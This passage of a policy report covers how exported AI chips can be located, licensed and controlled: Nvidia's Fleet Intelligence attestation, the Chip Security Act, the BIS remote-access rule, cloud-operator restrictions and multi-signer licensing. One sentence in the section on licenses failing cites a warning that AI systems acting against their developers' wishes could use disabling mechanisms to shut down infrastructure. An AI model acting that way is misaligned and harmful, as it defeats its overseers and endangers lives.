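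Fleet Intelligence checks what a chip is through attestation. The agent sends the GPU's signed report to an Nvidia service, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-center hardware, but offers attestation only on the last two. An operator can therefore enroll an H100, which is a Hopper chip, but can't get this cryptographic proof of its identity. The H100 can produce attestation reports in other settings, which suggests that the limitation may be in the service rather than the hardware.

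It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence will verify location. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells operators to assign machines by hand to "compute zones", such as a data center, state or country. A new machine appears as unassigned until then. If an audit relied on these labels, attestation could prove which chip had sent the report, but the location would only be the operator's claim.

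Nvidia seems to have developed a delay-based method. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites an unnamed Nvidia official who said the company's software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had shown the feature privately before releasing it. A year later, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), relaying The Register, listed network delay among the data that Fleet Intelligence collects and that the chip's certificate authenticates.

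If Nvidia's server measures that delay by timing a fresh signed answer, the owner can't make the chip look closer than it is. If the agent measures and reports the delay instead, the owner might falsify it by altering the agent, which runs on the owner's computer. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location for audits.

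In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs considered the optional version of the software unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Exame relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had made the software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for new cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. It was unclear whether existing partners would also have to adopt it.

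On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to non-US *neoclouds*, cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. They must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to meet House committees, as lawmakers were asking whether the company had done enough to keep its chips out of China.

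Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. The obvious penalty would be to withhold future supply, but that would do little to deter a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear. The requirement as announced also doesn't seem to cover companies that buy GPUs for their own use, because they are not neoclouds.

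Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each had the computing power of three H100s, they would amount to about 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. They presumably also belong to Nvidia's more cooperative customers, since most enrolled while the service was optional.

### The Chip Security Act

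Congress may soon require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require AI chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip.

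The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. A mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Ping-based checks and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would all qualify. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and one would be enough. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents audits as the option for air-gapped data centers, which can't answer pings.

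The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. That wording suits a software check on existing chips better than the enclosures and off-switches still in development. The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad would seem not to be covered as long as it stayed with the same owner.

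Rehman, who says she has no legal background, compares the deadlines with those in the original bill.

| Step | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up reports of diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish an assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
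| Require the enhanced mechanisms | Commerce *shall* require them | Commerce *may* require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the president signed the March version in December 2026, the basic mechanism could arrive as late as December 2027 and the enhanced ones as late as December 2030. Commerce could move faster. Rehman suspects that the chip industry lobbied for the longer periods.

She also criticizes the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, or presumably bring borrowed chips back for the day. Nuclear inspectors make random visits for this reason. The bill doesn't forbid random audits, so Commerce could require them.

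A less conspicuous change, to what exporters must report, may matter more. The original bill required them to report credible evidence of diversion. The March version would require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the original wording, an exporter might not have reported a chip that didn't respond, because a lack of response isn't evidence of diversion. The new wording would eventually require a report. BIS would get many more reports, most of them probably about broken or idle hardware, and would have to decide which to pursue. The bill lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which would help with that decision, but Rehman notes that it doesn't require one.

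None of these provisions requires a chip to stop working. The final text will determine whether the law permits or forbids kill switches and *geofencing*, which would prevent a chip from running outside an approved area. In early December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, with minimal changes, to the annual defense bill. The last approval came on December 3 from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Congress had not yet released or voted on the text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law.

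### Objections to tracking

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. That position is now hard for Nvidia to maintain, since the company has demonstrated a delay-based method and requires some customers to verify their chips' locations. The CAIS Action Fund also claims that Nvidia agrees it can build a software-based check. But the companies still have a point about testing, because checking 100,000 GPUs whose owners mostly volunteered shows little about how the system would perform against owners who copy keys or disconnect their chips.

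Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The argument is more persuasive against continuous tracking of every chip than against an occasional check that a chip is outside China. Checking a million chips once a day would average about 12 exchanges a second, which is very little for a modern network. Most of the expense would come from following up on failed checks, which would often depend on the cooperation of the country where the chip was last seen.

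The article's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore could be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks, and even a perfect delay-based check would verify only the location. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in an approved Malaysian data center without moving any chips, so their signed responses would be genuine and fast enough to pass the check.

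## Restricting rented computing through the cloud operator

When a company rents GPUs, the cloud operator can restrict their use without changing the chips. The operator decides who gets an account, how many machines the account can use and how those machines connect, and it can shut them down. It needs only the software and switches it already uses to run its business. But these restrictions depend entirely on the operator, who may refuse to apply them or lie about having done so.

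### From opening an account to closing it

An operator can start by finding out who its customers are. A small customer may need only an email address and a payment card, but someone who wants a large cluster usually has to negotiate a contract. At $2 an hour per GPU, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year. Few customers spend that much, so it is practical for an operator to check who owns each one.

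The operator then allocates machines, commonly by giving each account a quota of GPUs that the customer must ask to raise. It also configures the network, so it can limit how many of a customer's GPUs exchange data at high speed. For instance, it could rent a company 512 GPUs for answering users' questions but connect them in groups of eight, with slow links between the groups. This has the same effect as RAND's fixed set without the problem of replacing broken chips, because the operator can move the customer to a working server and update the settings.

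During the rental, the operator's billing and fault records give it some evidence of what the customer is doing. If the operator finds a reason to end the rental, it can cancel the customer's passwords, stop the virtual machines or cut the power. The customer has no reserve of unused operating licenses to keep the chips running, as the owner of a licensed chip might. If the operator cuts off a customer by mistake, it can quickly turn the machines back on.

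A customer who is cut off can continue training on another operator's machines from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to resume. A checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 1.1 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 15 minutes. A customer who sent one elsewhere every hour would lose little more than an hour's training. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit outgoing data before it suspected anything.

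### What the operator can observe

How much the operator can find out depends on how it rents out the machine.

On an ordinary virtual machine, the operator's software runs underneath the customer's. The operator could read the virtual machine's memory and disks to find the customer's programs, but contracts and privacy laws usually restrict such searches, and customers with valuable models wouldn't accept them. The operator may also see little of the GPU's work directly, because the virtual machine often controls the GPU through its own driver.

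Customers who train large models often rent whole servers, an arrangement known as *bare metal*. They install their own operating system, with none of the cloud operator's software underneath. The operator can still use a separate management chip to measure the server's power use and temperature and to turn the server off. It can also measure the flow of data through its network switches.

*Confidential computing* hides more of the customer's work from the operator. It runs the work in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory and, on GPUs that support it, also protects work on the GPU. A determined operator could attempt hardware attacks like TEE.fail because it has possession of the server, but it couldn't do so routinely.

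| | Virtual machine | Whole rented server | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, for how many GPUs and how long | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Power use and amount of network traffic | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Programs and data in memory | Readable in principle | Not readable in normal operation | Encrypted |
| Which program is running | Discoverable by searching the memory | Known only if the customer reveals it | Known only if the customer reveals it, but attestation can prove the answer |
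| Ending access | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

The last two rows suggest how an operator could restrict a customer without reading its data. Suppose a customer wants 2,000 GPUs to run a finished model. The operator could require an attestation report showing that the machines are running an approved inference program, and shut down any machine that stopped sending valid reports. Without such proof, the operator would have to guess from power use and traffic what the machines were running, and would face the same false alarms and disguised workloads that make training hard to tell from inference on the chip itself.

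Operators also need a way to report their suspicions. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This would help an honest operator that worries about breaching confidentiality, but one that wants to keep a lucrative customer would presumably not file a report.

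### The rule of November 2026

The US government's main attempt to restrict rented computing is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the public comment period ends. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in another country, which was simpler than smuggling and seemed to be legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of that demand to data centers that served customers in China.

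The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations, which requires a company to have an export license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million *aggregate TPP* to certain foreign companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. The rule covers foreign companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and 19 others.

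For example, suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to an operator in Japan.

1. The seller asks the operator for the results of its customer checks.
2. If the operator expects to rent 700 of the chips to companies with Chinese parents, the total is about 11.1 million TPP, and the seller doesn't need a license under this section.
3. If it expects to rent them 800, the total is about 12.7 million, and the seller needs a license. BIS decides each application case by case.
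4. If the operator won't provide the information, or can't, the regulations presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.
5. If the operator starts with 700 and later rents out another 100, the operator itself has to get BIS's permission.

Step 5 extends the rule to chips already installed. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the foreign country, even though the chips don't move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty to comply falls on whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. American companies' overseas data centers are not exempt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a seller that ships without a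 license must also warn the buyer about this duty.

Operators that exceeded the threshold before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The penalty for failing to do so is to "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is therefore threatening to restrict an operator's future chip shipments, the same pressure Petrie suggested for owners who refuse firmware updates.

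The customer checks must cover ownership as well as location. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China. A data center must also check for direct or indirect *control*, so that companies can't avoid the rule through spin-offs. If the Beijing company sold most of its shares in the subsidiary but still chose its directors, the subsidiary might no longer have a Chinese parent on paper, but a proper check should still reveal the connection. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the control requirement as a broad definition of an ultimate parent, which the rule seems to adopt through a note about due diligence.

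The rule adds up a customer's chips across an operator's *linked data centers*, so the operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among them. Data centers are linked if their networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable between them.

The threshold applies to inference as well as training. A data center would need a license to let a Chinese retailer run a customer-service chatbot for shoppers in Brazil on 800 H100s. It would not need one if the retailer used the chips only to recommend products, because the rule exempts *commercial recommender systems* as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The operator can easily count chips from billing records, but this exemption depends on what the chips are doing. If the customer rents a whole server or uses confidential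 computing, the operator would mostly have to accept the customer's word or demand proof through attestation.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. As far as this rule is concerned, an American operator that needs a license to rent a Chinese company 800 GPUs in Malaysia could rent it 10,000 in Virginia without one. This is odd if the aim is to limit Chinese companies' computing power, but it makes more sense for enforcement, since an American court can order an operator in Virginia to cut off a customer.

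### What 12 million TPP can do

National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The earlier rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. BIS had previously told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s use only about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

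The time these chips need for a training run is:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × utilization)

At 40 percent of the H100's dense 16-bit rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes:

10²⁵ ÷ (758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

That is about 386 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take between ten and eleven years. The chips would be obsolete long before then, so a customer just under the threshold can't train a frontier model at one data center.

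It could still train a useful model. DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about five months to train on 757 H800s, the type of chip DeepSeek used. Using 8-bit arithmetic more efficiently, or finding a better training method, would shorten these times further.

The threshold limits the rate of computing, not the total. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below it, but one that rents 1,000 for a week exceeds it, despite using less than a hundredth as much computing. A limit on total operations would correspond better to the size of a model, but someone would have to track each customer's use over months and across operators. Counting chips is a much simpler way for an operator to tell whether it needs a license today.

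### The older 50 percent test

BIS also claims that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited some of these rentals. Section 744.23 requires a license for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS now says this includes exports to a data center where such a company uses more than 50 percent of the computing power, even if another company owns the chips.

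A data center can fail one test and pass the other. If a small operator with 500 H100s rents 300 to a Chinese company, it fails the older test because the rental is 60 percent of its total, but passes the new one because the rental is only 4.7 million TPP. A large operator with 100,000 H100s that rents 5,000 to the same company passes the older test at 5 percent, but fails the new one because the rental is more than six times the threshold.

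Nvidia has applied a similar limit to its sales. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relays a CNBC report that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. On its own, that policy would allow the large operator's rental.

BIS says the older rule always had this meaning and that companies that violated it should disclose this voluntarily. An operator that signed a contract with a Chinese customer in 2024, believing it was legal, now has to decide whether to report itself, even though it may not agree that it broke the rule.

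### Whether the Commerce Department can regulate computing as a service

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, only the results of the program the user submitted.

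BIS's defense is that section 744.24 regulates the chips, not the service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods within foreign countries, and export rules often depend on what the buyer intends to do with the goods. A rule against selling chips to a data center that will serve a Chinese AI developer fits that pattern fairly well. The regulations already count a change in an item's end use as a transfer within a country.

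The argument is weaker for an existing data center that keeps the same chips and owner but takes on another customer. It is weaker still for one that changes nothing but must get a license within 90 days. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such an operator would be violating without the license. It thinks BIS's authority is unclear to the extent that BIS is requiring a license for the service itself.

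BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act weakens its case. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled technology, including through cloud services, and WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, when BIS issued the rule anyway. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

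BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the 2018 act as its authority for skipping the usual notice and comment period.

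Congress may settle part of the dispute through another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that it has provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers, and that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it and the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised version as a permanent ban on remote access to the most advanced chips. The act was not yet law in early December. If it passes, operators would have much less reason to question whether the government can restrict such rentals, although the details would depend on the final text.

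Even without a new law, many operators will probably comply. A lawsuit could take years, and an operator that expects to keep growing can't easily risk losing its supply of chips in the meantime. The provisions on new sales also look easier to defend than those on existing services, so a court could strike down only the latter.

### Customers who split or disguise their work

The threshold applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, not to each customer. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,500 in total, with every operator just below the limit.

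At 40 percent utilization, a single cluster of 7,500 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 39 days. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo make it possible to train on the same number of chips when they are split up, though less efficiently. If splitting the run tripled its length, in line with Rahman's estimate of the extra cost, it would take only about four months.

It isn't clear whether the rule would treat these ten sites as linked. The customer's software would make them share a workload, which is close to the definition, but no operator set up the connection and perhaps none knows about it. An operator that sees a customer exchanging data with an outside address every few hours has at best weak evidence of a link, since companies move data for many reasons. The chip seller knows even less, and its duty to get a license depends on what it knows.

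A regulator could detect the split by collecting every operator's records and adding up each customer's GPUs. The rule introduces monthly reports, but they cover chips that go to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where most other buyers now need a license. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), the reports include the product, the quantity, the parties and any additional end users. They don't record how much computing each cloud customer rents.

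Adding up the records would also fail if the customer rented under ten different names. Shell companies are as cheap to use for renting chips as for buying them. A carefully set up shell company would have a local director, an office and a plausible business, and its nominal owner would have no visible tie to China. The operator might notice that a company with six employees was paying $17.5 million a year for GPUs, and ask where the money came from.

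An intermediary with a real business is harder to detect. Suppose an AI company in Thailand rents 5,000 H100s, trains a model and delivers it to a customer in Shenzhen. The Thai company isn't a shell, and nobody in China logs in to the data center. Holland & Knight explains that the rule still applies if the seller of the chips has reason to know that the data center's customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. Often only the intermediary would know that. Resellers also make it harder to tell who is using the chips, because an operator that rents 10,000 GPUs to a smaller cloud company deals with one customer, while that company may have hundreds.

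Even so, a shell company that rents chips is a smaller problem than one that buys them. When investigators discover that a shell company has bought chips and sent them to China, the chips are already gone. If the company only rented them, the operator can end its access within minutes and rent the same machines to someone else. The company still keeps the results of the work it did before anyone noticed. With 5,000 H100s, it could complete 10²⁵ operations in about two months, so a yearly review of customers would be too slow.

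### Operators who collude or are out of reach

All these controls depend on the operator being willing to apply them. An operator that earns most of its revenue from a forbidden customer has a strong reason not to. It could record a customer in Shenzhen as being in Kuala Lumpur, or report 700 rented GPUs instead of 7,000. The chip seller depends on the operator for information about customers, so well-prepared false records could pass everyone's checks.

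Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, is an example of how long a company can remain under suspicion. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite the New York Times, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist. Public allegations that Megaspeed helped provide restricted chips to China remain unproven. CyberScoop mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

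The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy more American chips, but it doesn't disable the chips the company already has. The Commerce Department also can't log in to Megaspeed's servers and close a customer's account.

A regulator that distrusts an operator needs evidence the operator can't fake. Inspectors could compare the operator's electricity bills with its reported rentals, or trace customers' payments. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could help show that the chips are present and busy, but not who is renting them. To limit what the chips do without relying on the operator, the regulator would need a restriction in the chips themselves, such as an operating license, and would have to treat the operator as a hostile owner.

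BIS can put pressure on governments as well as companies. In the November rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Such threats may work on a country that hosts a few large data centers and wants more. They're less useful against China, which the United States already restricts heavily.

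Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, as set out in the Federal Register, one condition for approving exports is that the Chinese recipient use rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. This is awkward because the US government would rely on a data center in China to turn away customers that the United States objects to and that China may want to support. If the data center admitted them, BIS could refuse it further chips, but the chips it already had would keep running.

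## Who should hold the controls: abuse, failure, sovereignty and law

An operating license lets a regulator restrict a chip without trusting the company that runs the data center. But the owner then has to trust whoever signs the licenses, because the signer can stop the chip by not renewing its license.

### One signer or several

The manufacturer is the easiest choice because it already signs the chip's firmware, knows which chips it has made and has servers that deliver updates to customers. CNAS leaves the question open, describing a license key that either the manufacturer or a regulator would renew. But a manufacturer may lose a customer by refusing a license, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Sastry and colleagues object similarly to letting cloud companies decide who gets large amounts of computing power, because the companies profit from granting too much. A manufacturer could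 also be too strict when that suited it, for example by delaying licenses for customers who had bought a rival's networking equipment.

A government agency doesn't depend on sales and answers to courts and elected officials, but it can still license the wrong people. In 2026 the US Commerce Department cleared the Chinese company New Matrix to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation that found an empty shell at New Matrix's listed address and little evidence that the company exists. Its owners have ties to a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024. An agency that signed operating licenses would probably rely on the same kind of background check, although each renewal would give it a chance to correct a mistake.

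Sastry and colleagues also warn that powerful companies may try to use the state's control over computing for their own ends. Owners in other countries would have even less protection, since they can't vote the government out. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes a complaint by France's AI Commission that President Biden's executive order on AI reinforced American dominance. That order mainly required companies to report what they were doing, so a license that let the US government stop a French company's chips would presumably meet much stronger resistance.

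Several signers could share the power to license chips. If a license needs k signatures out of n, any k signers can keep a chip running, and any n − k + 1 can stop it by refusing to sign. Suppose each signer's system is down on 1 percent of days, and each signer has a 1 percent chance per year of having its key stolen.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop a chip by refusing | Chance that licensing is down on a given day | Chance per year that a thief can forge licenses |
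|---|---|---|---|
| One, from the only signer | That signer | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | All three together | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | Any two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | Any one | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three signers is a good compromise, but the figures hold only if the signers fail independently. Three agencies using the same software could all go down, or lose their keys, on the same day.

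Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest protecting against abuse by requiring a license from only one of several major states. Those states could then disable a company's chips only if all of them refused a license. This would protect a company from a hostile foreign government, but it would also protect a reckless company whose own government was willing to keep issuing licenses.

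Sastry and colleagues compare requiring every signature to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorized person to open. They say it would prevent anyone from starting a dangerous training run alone, but would also let anyone with a veto block useful advances.

These arrangements do little if the manufacturer can still sign firmware by itself. In Petrie's design the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer could release a version with a different key or no license check. The parties that share control of the licenses therefore also need to share control of the firmware.

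### How states could change the rules together

FlexHEGs, the chips with a separate guarantee processor that enforces rules, would share control in this way. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, the processor holds the public keys of a few *approvers*, probably major states or groups of states. It accepts new firmware only if all of them have signed it. The rules are part of the firmware, so no approver can change them alone.

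Suppose three blocs agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it passes certain safety tests.

1. All three sign firmware that contains the rule. It has a limited lifetime, such as three months, which a clock on each chip tracks.
2. Before it expires, the blocs negotiate the next version. If all three sign, owners have to install it before the old one runs out.
3. If they can't agree, two of the three can sign an extension, which keeps the old rules in force.
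4. If they can't agree on an extension either, the chips lock down or fall back to a stricter set of baseline rules.

Without the third step, any bloc could demand concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips stop. A bloc that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips would be especially dangerous, because it could refuse to sign anything, wait for its rivals' chips to lock down, and carry on alone.

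Extensions create another opportunity to cheat. If one signature were enough, a bloc could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Requiring a majority of signatures makes this harder, though two blocs could still collude against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

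The approvers could also change the rules by majority vote, which would be faster. But a majority could then slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, but then the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be.

Baseline rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would limit what even a unanimous group could do. For example, the rules could always let a chip in a small enough cluster run anything, and might permit certain approved models forever. Aarne and Petrie concede that early versions would struggle to implement such rules. A simpler protection is to let owners decline updates, since they would then install only those that loosened the rules. But owners could also decline a fix for a security flaw, or a restriction that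 everyone later agreed was necessary.

States may prefer chips that only prove what they have done and don't enforce anything. The other states would respond to a violation by political means or by leaving the agreement. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two kinds of agreement, in which a state gains by cheating first if:

V × (1 − D) × W > 1

The 1 on the right is the value of keeping the agreement. V is the value of winning an AI race, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and W is the chance that whoever cheats first would win. If V is 1.5 and D is 10 percent, cheating is better than keeping the agreement only when W is above 74 percent. If V is 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent.

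Enforced rules could raise W, because a state that caught a rival cheating would still have to free its own chips before it could respond. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. The percentages are only illustrative. The model also assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, so a state that considered losing less bad would have more reason to cheat than the model implies.

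### When a license doesn't arrive

A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's 2025 blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* pointed out that in a data center that blocks outside connections, a remote control can only do nothing or disable the chip. Engineers call these *failing open* and *failing closed*.

A chip that fails open keeps running when it loses contact with the licensing service. This lets a hospital keep working through an outage, but it also lets a hostile owner evade the controls by unplugging a cable. Chips that fail closed prevent this evasion by shutting down, though an outage may then force the hospital to stop work. Because the chip can't distinguish an outage from a deliberate disconnection, somebody has to decide in advance whether it is worse to let a hostile owner keep running or to shut down a legitimate user.

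NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's public case against remote disabling, lists CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars among the equipment that contains its GPUs. This is a good argument against putting an off-switch in every GPU, but a weaker one against the main proposals, since CNAS would concentrate on data-center chips and Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing. A hospital that sent its scans to a model in a rented data center could still lose the service if the operator's licenses ran out.

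Expired permissions have already caused large accidental outages. In August 2008 an update to VMware's software for running virtual machines contained leftover code that treated the product's license as expired. Customers around the world could not start their virtual machines, although those already running kept going. In December 2018 millions of mobile customers, including O2's in Britain and SoftBank's in Japan, lost service in an outage that Ericsson blamed on an expired certificate in its network software. O2 took about a day to recover.

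Staggering the expiry dates would limit the damage. Suppose 10,000 chips have 18-day licenses with no spares, and the licensing service fails for three days. If the expiry dates are evenly spread, about 1,700 chips will stop. If the licenses all expire together, either every chip will stop or none will. A company answering customers' questions would much rather lose 1,700 chips than risk losing them all. A company in the middle of a training run might not care, because losing a few hundred could hold up the rest.

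If chips fail closed, an attacker could disable them without stealing any keys, by keeping the licensing service offline until their licenses ran out. This would be hard if every chip had 54 days of licenses in reserve, but fairly easy if each had only one day's. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, or AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, could use a disabling mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure, which could endanger lives as well as cost money.

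Falling back to Aarne and Petrie's baseline rules would avoid the worst of this. A hospital's eight-GPU server could keep analyzing scans while a 10,000-GPU cluster stopped training. But the chips would have to detect how large their cluster was, and nobody has yet worked out where to put a check that the owner can't fool.

### Backdoors, copy protection and open designs

Nvidia argued in a statement on August 5, 2025, that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It contrasted this with defense in depth, in which several layers of protection keep one flaw from compromising the whole system. It also rejected the comparison with phone features such as remote wiping, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use them. It said a kill switch would be more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

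Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the keys so that it could decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the system. The best known, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the strong encryption but stop the government from reading their messages. That supports Nvidia's claim that such mechanisms fail, but here the failure helped the users the government wanted to monitor.

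Much of Nvidia's statement is about secret backdoors, whereas the proposals for operating licenses are public. But the government was also open about the Clipper Chip's purpose, and people still didn't trust it. Nvidia's point about single points of failure also applies to a fully documented license system, because anyone who stole the signing key could forge licenses.

Anyone who controls Nvidia's firmware signing key can already produce an update that disables a chip, although the owner would normally have to install it. Customers accept this risk because they need security fixes and trust Nvidia not to misuse the key. A license system would add a key whose holder could stop a chip without the owner installing anything.

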